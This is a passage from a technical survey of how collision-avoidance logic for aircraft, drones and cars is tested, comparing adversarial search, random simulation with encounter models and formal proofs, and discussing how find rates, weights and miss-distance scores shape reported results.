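Another approach, used in *ARC* (2021), limits a hostile lead car's actions in advance so that the car behind can always prevent a collision. Any crash is then the follower's mistake. This works only if the limits are right, and it excludes the more violent attacks that a malicious driver might try.

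Simpler methods assign fault based on the crash itself. Under the rules in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), ownship is at fault if it drives into a vehicle ahead, but not if it was standing still. Such rules are easy to automate, but they can assign fault to a car that could not have avoided the crash. If an intruder cuts in 5 metres ahead and brakes hard, ownship is at fault for hitting it, even if ownship braked immediately and as hard as it could. Under RSS, ownship might not be at fault for the same crash.

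Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, call a collision avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, ownship had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop, which their formula puts at about 32 metres for a speed of 20 metres per second. By this test, 39.8 per cent of the collisions they found with CARLA's built-in autopilot were avoidable in one set-up and 80.3 per cent in another, which used a different speed policy for ownship. They admit that the test is crude. For example, it counts a collision as avoidable if ownship was struck from behind with clear road ahead, although braking would only have made the collision worse.

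The most direct way to determine whether the tested system is to blame for a crash is to replay the encounter with a better driver. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) hold the intruder's path fixed and replace ownship's responses with those of a model of a "careful and competent" driver, a standard from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. If the model avoids the crash, the tested system is to blame. Differential stress testing similarly used one collision-avoidance system as the baseline for another.

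Xiao and colleagues applied this check to collisions with a learned driving program. The program was at fault in 7.3 per cent of the collisions generated by STRIVE, an earlier search method, 44.8 per cent of those from SafeSim, another earlier method, and 88.7 per cent of those from their own. Much of the difference may come from how the intruder moves. STRIVE's intruders exceeded the physical limits the team set for a car in 36 per cent of time steps, compared with 0.04 per cent for the new method. When the team gave its own intruder a simpler model of motion, the share of collisions in which the program was at fault fell to 45.2 per cent.

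This result also depends on the choice of reference model. Two other models avoid 79.7 and 97.1 per cent of the collisions, compared with 88.7 per cent for the first, and only 73.8 per cent are avoided by all three. The reference drivers can brake but not steer away, so a collision may be judged unavoidable when the system should have swerved. On roundabouts, where braking alone often does not help, the share avoided falls to 57.5 per cent.

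Because its path is fixed, the intruder is also easier to avoid than a real attacker would be. If the careful driver slows down, the replayed intruder stays on its old course and misses, whereas a hostile driver would adjust. The replay therefore shows that a careful driver could have avoided that particular path, but not whether the same driver could have escaped the attacker.

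## Random simulation and mathematical proof as alternatives to search

To show that a careful driver could escape an attacker who adapts, testers need a mathematical proof that covers every path the attacker could choose. Search also doesn't measure how often a system fails in ordinary traffic. Testers estimate that rate by simulating large numbers of random encounters. Researchers have applied both proof and simulation to the hand-written rules of TCAS II and the optimised tables of ACAS X. NASA has also proved properties of a rule-based alerting system for drones.

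### Drawing encounters from a model of real traffic

Random simulation measures risk only if each kind of encounter is as common in the simulator as in real airspace. Katz and colleagues describe the usual encounter model as a pair of Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each quantity depends on the others. The first draws the starting situation, such as altitudes and speeds, and the second draws how these change from one moment to the next. Aircraft fly faster at higher altitudes, for example, so a model that drew speed and altitude independently would produce many encounters that never occur.

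One US model uses 5.8 million encounters recorded by 180 radars over 90 days, according to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*. Data are much scarcer for new kinds of aircraft. Stroeve notes in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the developers of ACAS Xu, the drone version, used models of crewed aircraft because they had too few radar records of drones. The accuracy of their risk estimates therefore depends on how much drones fly like crewed aircraft.

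An encounter model also saves computing time because it skips the uneventful hours between encounters. The simulations in EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* represent about thirty billion flight hours, roughly 400 times the world's yearly jet traffic.

The standard safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Chabert used it to measure the benefit of the TCAS II repair. Suppose 1,000 of a million simulated encounters end in an NMAC without the system. With it, 80 of those still do, and so do 20 others that would have passed safely. The risk ratio is 100/1,000, or 10 per cent. The estimates that TCAS cuts risk by factors of about 8 and 62 correspond to risk ratios of about 12.5 and 1.6 per cent. The ratio combines NMACs that the system failed to prevent with those it induced, so a tester who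 wants to distinguish them has to count them separately.

### How much a run without failures tells a tester

Suppose n independent random encounters produce no NMAC. If the true probability of an NMAC is p, a result this clean has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher than this bound, the tester would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

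The computing times below are extrapolated from the speeds in *What Matters*, where an eight-core PC simulated 50,000 encounters in 10 minutes for TCAS II and 20 minutes for ACAS Xa.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on p | Time for TCAS II | Time for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 14 months | 2.3 years |

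Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. The tester generates dangerous encounters more often than the encounter model would, then gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. If a type of encounter has a probability of one in a million under the model, but the tester generates it with a probability of one in a hundred, each NMAC of that type counts as one ten-thousandth of an NMAC.

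Katz and colleagues warn that a good altered generator is hard to design. The cross-entropy method, which the cruise-control study used as an optimiser, can adjust the generator over several rounds. But if the generator almost never produces the encounters in which the system fails, the estimate will probably be too low. The 3/n bound does not apply to weighted runs, so it does not protect against this error.

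### Varying the sensors and the pilots

Most validation studies run each encounter only once. *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) introduced CAVEAT, a simulator that can run the same encounter many times with different conditions. It can give each altimeter a fixed error for the whole encounter, add smaller errors that change every second, and make pilots respond late, weakly or not at all.

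*What Matters* used CAVEAT to compare TCAS II and ACAS Xa. The main tests covered four types of encounter, with 50,000 encounters per type and 20 runs per encounter. Both aircraft carried the same system, and every encounter would have ended in an NMAC at 12,000 feet without it. The table gives NMACs per 10,000 runs, first for TCAS II and then for ACAS Xa.

| Pilots' behaviour | Straight paths | Turns | Changes of vertical speed | Both turns and changes |
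|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow every RA in the standard way | 0.01 / 0 | 20.8 / 0.5 | 18.0 / 16.0 | 39.3 / 34.3 |
| One never responds | 48 / 22 | 106 / 103 | 213 / 153 | 333 / 398 |
| Each has a 10% chance of ignoring all RAs | 111 / 103 | 134 / 119 | 163 / 154 | 195 / 211 |
| Each has a 10% chance of ignoring the first RA but may follow later ones | 12 / 14 | 39 / 31 | 47 / 43 | 76 / 95 |

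When both crews obey, ACAS Xa does far better than TCAS II in encounters with turns alone. In the published example, TCAS II gives its first RAs about five seconds before closest approach, while ACAS Xa tells the climbing aircraft to level off 27 seconds before. Lee and colleagues' differential search had found a similar TCAS II failure, the double horizontal crossing. The simulation also measures how often TCAS II fails in these turning encounters, which is about once in 500. When one crew does not respond, the two systems do almost equally badly.

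In the third row, both crews ignore their RAs in 1 per cent of runs, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That accounts for about 100 NMACs in every cell, which no advisory logic could prevent. The real share of ignored RAs is uncertain. A pilot survey suggests about 11 per cent, but in US radar data on 80,955 encounters, pilots followed only 62 per cent of climb and descend RAs. If each crew independently ignored 38 per cent of RAs in dangerous encounters too, both would ignore them about 14 per cent of the time. That is probably too pessimistic, because pilots often ignore an RA when they can see the other aircraft and are already avoiding it.

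The study also counted induced NMACs by simulating encounters in which the aircraft would have narrowly missed each other without a system. When the aircraft changed vertical speed but did not turn, TCAS II induced 0.85 NMACs per 10,000 runs and ACAS Xa induced 1.22. In encounters that would have been NMACs without a system, ACAS Xa prevented about 2 more per 10,000 than TCAS II. ACAS Xa therefore results in fewer NMACs overall only if there are fewer than about five narrow misses for each encounter that would have been an NMAC. That ratio can't be determined from the study's artificial encounters, so the comparison needs an encounter model fitted to traffic.

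Small sensor errors can change the outcome of an encounter. In one encounter on straight paths, with only one crew responding and the same flight plans in every run, TCAS II produced 13 NMACs in 20 runs and ACAS Xa produced 5. In one TCAS II run, the system instructed the responding aircraft to climb, and the two aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically. In another, it instructed the aircraft to descend faster, and they passed 53 feet apart vertically.

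The usual validation method adds altimeter errors only after the simulation, so it misses their effect on the RA. In one of Stroeve's ACAS Xa encounters, the aircraft miss each other by 1,376 feet in the error-free run. The combined altimeter error has a standard deviation of about 76 feet, so turning this miss into an NMAC would take an error of almost 17 standard deviations. Yet some runs with ordinary sensor errors end in an NMAC, because the errors change the RA. In the three encounter types with turns or changes of vertical speed, the usual method underestimated NMAC probability by 5 to 7 per cent for TCAS II and by 9 to 39 per cent for ACAS Xa.

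Stroeve suggests that designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to simulations that used this shortcut. The study does not test that explanation, but the possibility is a good reason to validate a system with models other than those used to design it. A favorable result from the designers' own simulator may partly reflect assumptions built into both the simulator and the system.

A late response can also be worse than none. In another of Stroeve's ACAS Xa encounters, the aircraft pass 659 feet apart vertically with standard pilots and 450 feet apart if one crew ignores its RAs. If that crew responds slowly instead, it has only just begun to follow its first RA when the system reverses that RA, and the result is an NMAC.

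CAVEAT runs each encounter more than once, which can make the 3/n bound too low. On straight flight paths with both crews following its advisories, ACAS Xa had no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in a million runs, and the study reports a bound of 3 in a million. But those runs contain only 50,000 different encounters, so for a weakness that depends mainly on the flight paths, the bound is closer to 3/50,000, or 60 in a million.

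van Beek (2021), in *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, used CAVEAT to vary features of an encounter systematically, with 10,000 runs per randomised case. That is enough to measure an NMAC probability of 1 per cent to within about a fifth of its value, but a case without any NMAC still leaves a bound of 3 in 10,000.

ACAS Xa generally had fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than TCAS II and kept aircraft farther apart vertically. The angle between the aircraft's courses strongly affected TCAS II but had little or no effect on ACAS Xa. When one aircraft levelled off before closest approach, TCAS II did better if that aircraft had been descending, and ACAS Xa did better if it had been climbing. The reverse was true when the aircraft kept climbing or descending steadily. The mix of manoeuvres in a test set can therefore favour one system.

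ACAS Xa and TCAS II were both most sensitive to three settings: the probability that a pilot follows the first RA, the average delay, and the size of the altimeter error. Making one of these twice as bad roughly doubled the NMAC probability for ACAS Xa and usually had less effect on TCAS II. Worsening the delay settings separately raised the NMAC probability, but worsening them all together lowered it. Van Beek does not explain this reversal, but it suggests that adding up effects measured one at a time can be misleading.

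### A game against an intruder that can manoeuvre

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) replace random draws with a proof that covers every manoeuvre an intruder could make within set limits. Earlier proofs for ACAS X assumed that the intruder flew straight.

The encounter is modeled as a game. ACAS X first issues an advisory that satisfies a safety condition. The ownship's pilot then chooses a vertical acceleration of at most a_max. The intruder may then choose a new vertical acceleration, up to a limit c, any number of times. The pilot wins if no NMAC ever occurs. The intruder need not be hostile, since a confused pilot could make the same moves.

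The safety condition concerns the path of an aircraft that only just complies with the advisory. Suppose two level aircraft approach head-on at the same altitude, and ownship receives an RA to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. At the minimum acceleration of a quarter of g, it reaches that speed after about 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet. Its height after t seconds is then

height = 25t − 39 feet

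This exceeds 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If the intruder flies straight, the advisory is therefore safe when the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally at that moment. The 5.6-second figure is for a pilot who responds immediately, as in the basic models. A five-second delay would raise it to about 10.6 seconds.

If the intruder can manoeuvre vertically, the pilot has to allow for the worst it could do. With a_lo as the minimum acceleration for complying with an advisory, the winning strategy is:

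- accelerate at a_lo + c in the advised direction until the aircraft are separating vertically at the target speed
- then keep accelerating at c in that direction

Even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction at its maximum, c, ownship's acceleration relative to it is (a_lo + c) − c = a_lo. The safety condition for an intruder that flies straight therefore still holds, provided that a_max is at least a_lo + c. Cleaveland and colleagues checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. They also built models in which the intruder changes its horizontal closing speed or ACAS X follows one advisory with another.

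This is a much stronger result than a simulation that finds no failures, but it shows only that the pilot has a manoeuvre that avoids collision, not that the pilot will fly it. If the intruder can accelerate at a quarter of g, the strategy requires half of g at first, twice the acceleration of the standard response to a first RA. The model's conditions limit acceleration but not vertical speed. If c is a tenth of g, 20 seconds of the strategy's second step would add about 3,900 feet a minute to ownship's vertical speed, more than many aircraft could manage in a climb.

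The Überlingen collision illustrates the gap. The Tupolev's descent was the sort of manoeuvre the game allows an intruder to make against the Boeing. To win, the Boeing would have had to descend fast enough to outpace the Tupolev whatever it did, but a TCAS II RA gives a fixed vertical speed to aim for.

The theorem also applies only when the advisory satisfies the safety condition, and it does not show that the ACAS X table always gives such an advisory. Checking the whole table would be impractical, because its core has about 29 million regions and would produce at least half a trillion cases. Engineers can instead test individual advisories against the condition. An advisory that fails may still be harmless if a later one can correct it, which is why Cleaveland and colleagues added the models with more than one advisory.

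### Proofs about alerts in DAIDALUS and TCAS II

DAIDALUS is NASA's rule-based alerting and guidance software for drones. It warns the remote pilot before another aircraft comes too close to be "well clear", a boundary much wider than an NMAC. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, define a violation using rules similar to those of TCAS II. By default, two aircraft are in violation if they are within 450 feet vertically and meet either of these horizontal conditions:

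- they are within 4,000 feet of each other
- they are on course to pass within 4,000 feet, and modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds

NASA's *Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)* describes a detection algorithm that calculates when a violation will occur, assuming that neither aircraft manoeuvres. The NASA team wrote the DAIDALUS algorithms in the language of the theorem prover PVS and proved that they compute what their mathematical specifications require. The US standard for drone detect-and-avoid systems, DO-365, includes DAIDALUS in an appendix.

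Correct detection can still give little warning. When two aircraft fly side by side at the same speed and altitude, 6,000 feet apart, the algorithm correctly predicts no violation. If the intruder then turns towards ownship and closes at 200 feet a second, modified tau is about 17 seconds and the pair is already in violation. The earlier prediction was correct under the specification, which assumes that both aircraft fly straight.

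Proof also helped engineers choose the definition of "well clear". A presentation by NASA lists three properties that the standards panel required of any definition:

- with suitable thresholds, the boundary encloses the region in which TCAS would alert
- both aircraft always agree on whether they are well clear
- two aircraft flying straight are in violation during at most one unbroken period

Checking these properties helped the panel discard two of the three proposed definitions. Simulation might have exposed the same flaws, but only if the random encounters included a counterexample.

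For TCAS II, *A Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System(TCAS-II) Resolution Advisory Algorithm* presents an algorithm that predicts when a simplified model of the rules will issue an RA. It proves that the algorithm identifies every two-aircraft geometry that leads to an RA within a chosen time, given accurate positions and speeds and a simple model of motion. The algorithm could replace part of the search for false intruders, since it can check directly whether a given false track would trigger an RA. It does not predict whether following the RA would prevent a collision.

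### When a test finds no failure

| Method | What a result without failures supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | This search did not reach a failure | Whether failures exist, and how common they are |
| Random simulation with n independent runs | With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate under the encounter model is below about 3/n | Rarer failures, and errors in the model |
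| Completed proof | No failure exists in the mathematical model | Whether the real system and encounters fit the model |

The York team's tests of ORCA-3D show that a search that finds no failures can be weak evidence of safety. Two of the genetic searches found none, and a developer who had run only one of them could have concluded that the rules were sound. The random search also found none, but it at least supported a bound on the failure rate.

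A tester can learn more from a search that finds no failures by first trying the method on a known fault, such as the one in the reversal rule of TCAS II version 7.0. If the method misses that fault, finding no failures in a new system means very little. The result is more encouraging if the method finds the known fault, but the new system may have one that is harder to reach.

Random simulation can miss a fault and still give a valid bound on the NMAC rate. If a fault causes an NMAC in one of every ten million encounters, three million runs have about a 74 per cent chance of missing it. The tester would then correctly report a rate below one in a million without knowing that the fault exists. An adversarial search might find the same fault in a few thousand runs if its score guides it towards the fault.

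An unfinished proof is harder to interpret than a simulation with no near mid-air collisions (NMACs). The system may have a fault, the stated conditions may be too weak, or the mathematicians may not have found a proof that exists. Unless the attempt produces a counterexample, it provides no failure to repair and no bound on the failure rate.

All three methods can also miss a problem that the requirement doesn't cover. Stroeve simulated two drones converging at 45 degrees at the same speed, with one following the guidance of ACAS Xu, which comes from optimised tables. That drone never passed the other, but the two came no closer than 1.4 kilometres, so a test that counted only NMACs would have recorded a success. When both drones followed the guidance, they kept moving away from each other and did not reach their destinations.

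## What the different scores measure

The result of an adversarial search depends on what the researchers chose to measure, as does the result of a test that counts only near mid-air collisions (NMACs). The table lists the main searches, where d is the closest distance between the aircraft.

| Search | Logic tested | What the adversary controls | Event sought | Objective | Headline number | Baseline |
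|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| York team, SVO | Fixed geometric rules | Starting geometry and speeds of two drones | Collision outside known patterns | 1/(1 + d) | At least 4 of 5 searches succeeded, with sensor errors | Random search: 0 of 5 |
| Zou and colleagues, ORCA-3D | Fixed geometric rules | Number and flight paths of up to ten intruders | Loss of 20-metre separation | Danger and simplicity, kept separate | 3 of 5 searches succeeded | Random search: 0 of 5 |
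| York team, ACAS Xu copy | Reconstructed optimised tables | Nine numbers that set the start | NMAC | Average closeness over 100 runs | Worst encounters: NMAC in 92–97% of runs | Random search: 83–88% |
| Lee and colleagues, AST | ACAS Xa prototype (optimised tables) | All pilots' intended flying, through random seeds | NMAC | NMAC first, then likelihood | 18 of 100 searches (two aircraft) | Random simulation: none in equal time |
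| Lee and colleagues, differential | TCAS II rules and ACAS Xa tables | The same | NMAC under one system only | Difference in outcome, plus likelihood | TCAS II alone failed on 39 paths, ACAS Xa alone on 28 | The other system |
| Smith and colleagues | ACAS X standard code (optimised tables) | Three settings of a false track | RA | Weighted alert score | RA on 44% of 6,000 flights | None |
| Warner and colleagues | Truck planner (rules and numerical optimisation) | Errors in the truck's perception | Collision | Collision and likelihood | 94.6% of 300 runs | Random simulation: 0% of 2,000 |
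| Sitorus and colleagues | Hand-written rule for ships | Waypoints of two other ships | Collision | Collision, with smooth courses towards the ship | 68 of 100 situations | Network without memory: slightly lower on average |
| Behzadan and Munir | Learned and model-predictive drivers | One car | Collision | Time in collision, less distance | 890 training episodes against the learned driver | 470 against the other driver |
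| Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues | Hand-written cruise control | Accelerator and brake of the lead car | Crash between the cars behind | Robustness | 1,840 successful attacks (free choice, steady speed) | Other optimiser: 869 |

Only one row concerns the hand-written rules of TCAS II, and only five have random search or random simulation as a baseline.

### What goes into a find rate

A find rate depends both on how many starting encounters can lead to a failure and on how often the search finds a failure that is there. When a search of ACAS Xa returned no NMAC, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was reachable from that starting encounter or the search had missed it. Their find rate of 18 per cent could mean that 18 of the 100 starting encounters can lead to an NMAC and the search succeeded on all of them, or that 90 can and it succeeded on one in five.

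The find rate also depends on the search budget. If each simulated encounter had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of ending in an NMAC, a search of 1,000 encounters would find at least one about 10 per cent of the time, one of 2,000 about 18 per cent, and one of 20,000 about 86 per cent, all against the same logic. Adaptive stress testing (AST) learns from its earlier attempts, so they are not independent, but its find rate also rose with computing time, and it is not known where it would have levelled off.

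In the false-intruder study, the rate of RAs varied with the starting encounters. Smith and colleagues report RAs on 68 per cent of descending flights, 30 per cent of climbing ones and 20 per cent of level ones. The figure for descending flights may be nearer 60 per cent, because the paper gives two different totals for them. Either way, a sample with more level flights would probably have produced a lower overall rate with the same ACAS X code.

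Researchers also decide which failures are fair. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two learned car controllers and discarded collisions in which the intruder had cut in or braked within a calculated safe distance. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, their formula gives a safe distance of 10 metres, which is a fixed minimum of 5 metres plus 5 metres for a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. A reaction time of one second would raise it to 30 metres and probably rule out some of the collisions they counted.

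A broad definition of failure can make a find rate look alarming. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) started from 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, an existing program that looks for failures in automated driving software. In 169 runs, or 17 per cent, the software failed at least one check. Of those 169, 150 had a red-light violation and only 23 had a collision, so the find rate for collisions alone was about 2 per cent.

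The failure rate can also depend on whether it is calculated per path or per start. In the differential search, ACAS Xa failed alone on 0.10 per cent of the returned paths but from 0.37 per cent of the starts, because each search returned ten paths.

The 18 per cent for ACAS Xa and the 44 per cent for false intruders are therefore not comparable. AST succeeded only if it brought two real aircraft within NMAC distance while both crews obeyed their RAs, whereas a false-intruder attack succeeded if it caused an RA for one second. The searches also differed in budget (2,000 simulated encounters per start against at most 20 iterations per flight), in how much the adversary could control and in their starting encounters.

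Sampling error is a smaller problem for these two figures. If the 100 starts are a random sample, the find rate for the AST set-up probably lies between 11 and 27 per cent. With 6,000 flights, the range for false intruders is about one percentage point either side of 44 per cent. Three of the York team's five genetic searches of ORCA-3D succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

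### How weights decide which alert is worse

A find rate counts a one-second alert the same as a one-minute alert. The weighted alert score for false intruders distinguishes them, but its ranking depends on the weights. The table compares two RAs using only the score's three RA terms: total time in an RA, the longest unbroken RA, and time in an RA that requires a vertical rate.

| RA | Last weight is 10 | Last weight is 5 |
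|---|---|---|
| 20 unbroken seconds, no vertical rate demanded | 100 + 100 + 0 = 200 | 100 + 100 + 0 = 200 |
| 10 unbroken seconds that demand a climb | 50 + 50 + 100 = 200 | 50 + 50 + 50 = 150 |

With the published weight of 10, the two alerts are equally bad. With a weight of 5, the longer alert is worse, and with any weight above 10, the climb is worse. The study's measurements don't show which ranking is right. That would require evidence about the harm each alert does, such as how often a 10-second climb brings an aircraft too close to other traffic.

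The smaller weights can also change which intruder the search selects. Suppose one false intruder counts as nearby for 60 seconds, causes a TA for 20 seconds, and causes a 10-second RA to climb. It scores 60 + 40 + 200, or 300. Another counts as nearby for 240 seconds, causes a TA for 40 of them, and causes no RA. It scores 240 + 80, or 320, so the search would select it over the one that caused an RA. Smith and colleagues counted RAs only for the highest-scoring intruder on each flight, so the 44 per cent could leave out flights on which the search found an intruder that caused a short RA but selected one that caused none.

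A tester can check how much the weights matter by ranking the same simulated encounters again with different weights. If the same encounters stay near the top, the exact values are unimportant. Zou and colleagues avoided choosing weights in their test of ORCA-3D by keeping danger and simplicity as separate scores, because they considered the two incomparable. Their search therefore returns a set of encounters instead of a single worst one, and someone still has to choose between them.

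Altitude deviation also depends on how it is calculated, although it seems a more objective measure of severity. For descending flights with an RA, the median largest deviation was 579 feet when Smith and colleagues ignored direction. When they counted deviations above the planned path as positive and those below as negative, the median was −118 feet. Some aircraft deviated well above their path and others well below it, so the signed median understates how far they typically deviated, but it is useful for showing which way aircraft tend to move.

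### Miss distance and likelihood

Most of the searches use some form of miss distance to decide which harmless encounter to develop further. This distance should shrink as the encounter gets closer to failure, but straight-line distance does not always do so. An intruder that passes 120 feet directly above ownship is 20 feet outside the vertical limit for an NMAC. One that passes 510 feet to the side at the same altitude is only 10 feet outside the horizontal limit, but its straight-line distance is more than four times as large. AST would therefore treat the overhead pass as much closer to failure.

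The York team's score for ORCA-3D fits its failure event better:

p = max(0, horizontal distance − H) + max(0, vertical distance − V)

H and V are the separation limits, both 20 metres in that study, and p is zero whenever the drones break both limits at once. With the NMAC limits instead, the two passes above would score 20 and 10, which ranks them correctly. The formula still weights vertical and horizontal feet equally, although 10 feet is a tenth of the vertical NMAC limit and only a fiftieth of the horizontal one.

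Likelihoods from different studies cannot be compared, because the studies define likelihood differently. Even within one study, a probability density depends on the units. Suppose the density at each second covers the aircraft's vertical speed. Measuring that speed in feet per minute instead of feet per second would divide the density by 60 at every step, because the same probability would be spread over a range of numbers 60 times as wide. Two paths of equal length would keep their order. But of the two published ACAS Xa failures, the one with a density about 12 times as high also lasted 12 seconds longer. The change of units would divide its density by a further 2 × 10²¹ over those extra seconds, which would reverse the order.

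This dependence on units can affect the search, because the simulator stops at an NMAC, so paths to different NMACs differ in length. Testers could remove it by dividing each path's density by the density of a typical flight of the same length.

### What a search costs

Researchers measure search effort in simulated encounters, computing time, or time per failure, and the choice can favour either guided or random search. In the ORCA-3D test, the genetic and random searches each simulated 100,000 encounters. The genetic searches took about 205 seconds on average and the random ones about 405, because the genetic algorithm tends to select encounters with fewer drones, which are quicker to simulate. Random search found no failures despite the extra computing time. In the openpilot tests, comparing equal numbers of tests would favour guided search, since each guided test took about 20 times as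 long as an unguided one.

The time needed to find each failure depends on whether preparation is counted. *SimFusion* (2026), a method for testing automated driving systems with simulators that differ in detail, needed 44 seconds per validated failure, or 62 seconds including the one-time preparation of its predictor, compared with 99 seconds for a method that replaces some simulations with a trained model.

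The 62 seconds per failure include 18 seconds for the predictor, whose total time is divided among the failures found in six searches. A team that ran only one search would find about a sixth as many failures, so the predictor would add about 108 seconds per failure, raising the total to about 152. Which method takes less time per failure may therefore depend on how often the tester will reuse the predictor.

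### Counting faults instead of failures

Optimisers tend to keep finding encounters similar to a failure they have already found, so the count of failing encounters can grow without revealing another fault. The three successful searches of ORCA-3D returned 20, 11 and 8 failing encounters. Zou and colleagues gave every failing encounter the same top score for danger, so only those with the fewest drones could stay in the final set. All 20 encounters from the first search therefore had the same number of intruders, nine, and may be variations on a single problem. The search with 11 failures found the one that needed only three intruders, the study's most useful result.

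Humeniuk and colleagues clustered similar failures so that engineers have fewer to study, as Warner and colleagues did for the truck. They first removed near-copies by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before the collision. They then wrote each remaining failure as a sequence of events, such as "intruder cuts in, intruder brakes, collision". The distance between two failures is the number of events that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. They linked each failure to its nearest neighbours and divided the resulting network into tightly connected groups. About 200 unique failures per controller fell into about 12 groups.

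Grouping failures also changed the comparison between search methods. Humeniuk and colleagues used either a genetic algorithm or random search to vary the starting conditions of collisions they had already found. For one of the two controllers, the genetic algorithm found 31 per cent more failures than random search but only slightly more groups, and the difference in groups was not statistically significant. The genetic algorithm would therefore suit a developer who wanted many examples, but it had little advantage for finding different kinds of failure.

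In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) grouped ACAS X failures with a decision tree. Their data contained 10,000 encounters from stress tests of a prototype with optimised tables, and 863 of these were NMACs. At each branch, the program searched for a short logical statement, of the form "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding", that best separated NMACs from safe encounters. The statements along a path through the tree describe the group at its end, which makes the groups easier to interpret than a list of similar flight paths.

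The published tree had 16 groups, six of them for NMACs. Two of these matched failures from the AST study, namely last-second manoeuvres towards the other aircraft and altitude crossings while a pilot was still reacting to the first RA. In another group, the aircraft crossed in altitude early and seemed to be separating, so ACAS X gave no RA, and then they turned back towards each other. A developer would treat these groups differently, since no reasonable system could prevent the last-second manoeuvres, while the NMACs after an early crossing result partly from the effort to avoid needless alerts.

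However, the number of groups is not a count of faults. The team limited the tree to four levels of branching, which allows at most 16 groups. The tree reached that limit, so a deeper one might have split the NMACs further. Some NMACs also fell outside the NMAC groups. The average accuracy and recall over 20 trials imply that trees of this kind placed about 84 per cent of unseen NMACs in the right groups.

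Groups also reflect how failures look, which may differ from why they happen. Late braking could cause both collisions after a cut-in and collisions behind a slowing car, but clustering would probably put them in separate groups. To test whether two groups share a cause, a developer can repair the suspected fault and replay the failures from both. If the repair prevents the failures in both groups and changes little else, they probably had the same cause.

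Some studies score variety directly. *SimFusion* reports an average failure coverage of 94 per cent and an average entropy of 0.45. Coverage usually means the share of known kinds of failure that a search finds, and entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread among those kinds. If a search finds 91 failures of one known kind and one failure of each of the other nine, its coverage is 100 per cent, but its entropy is only about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither measure can account for kinds of failure that nobody has found.

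### What a study should report

For readers to interpret a headline number, a study should report at least:

- the logic and version tested, and whether it was the official code or a reconstruction
- where the starting encounters came from, and how many there were
- what the adversary could control, within what limits, and how the simulated pilots or drivers responded
- the exact event counted and the full objective function, including its weights
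- the number of simulations and the computing time, including training and tuning
- the result of random search with the same starts, limits and computing time
- the number of failures, how many starts they came from, and how many kinds there were, with the grouping method
- what happened in the same encounters without the system, or with a reference system

Repeated searches are also necessary because one search may succeed or fail by luck. Humeniuk and colleagues allowed every method 4,000 steps, repeated each evaluation at least ten times, and reported both the statistical significance and the size of the differences.

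The two-aircraft AST study gives most of this information. It doesn't report how many failures of each kind it found or the outcomes with ACAS Xa switched off, so a developer cannot tell how many faults its 18 NMACs represent.

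## What the findings mean for approving a safety-critical controller

A regulator approves a collision-avoidance system on the basis of a written standard, millions of simulated encounters, flight tests and a long trial in ordinary service. A search for failures cannot replace these, however well a study reports it, but it helps developers find faults before approval, both in the hand-written rules of TCAS II and in the optimised tables of ACAS X.

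### How a system reaches approval

Katz and colleagues describe the same process for both systems. It begins in the committees of RTCA, a US standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, where regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions all have a say. They agree on a standard that sets out what the system must achieve, how to test it and what logic it must use. The standard is DO-185B for TCAS II and DO-385A for ACAS Xa. While the design is changing, the developers regularly show the committees their safety and alerting results, and independent groups often do their own evaluations.

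Most of these results come from simulation. The usual measures are the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the risk ratio, and the frequency of needless alerts, reversals and altitude crossings; they do not include a find rate. The ACAS X developers spent 15 months alternating between simulating the logic and adjusting it.

Flight tests can examine only a few situations, as *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) points out, and the aircraft must stay safely apart throughout. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests. The flights exposed several performance problems and gave the team data to check its simulators, but such tests are too few to show that a system meets its safety targets. Pilots then flew ACAS Xa in everyday operations for nine months, and the developers afterward changed the TA logic and adjusted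 the tracker. A similar trial of TCAS had led its developers to raise the low-altitude limit on alerts.

Once the standard is final, the FAA issues an order telling manufacturers how to build units that comply with it. A manufacturer must also show that the unit works properly on each type of aircraft, and separate guidance covers training and procedures for pilots and controllers. Monitoring continues once units are in service. Every unit broadcasts a message when it gives an RA, and an FAA programme combines these messages with surveillance data to look for problems.

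### Where search fits

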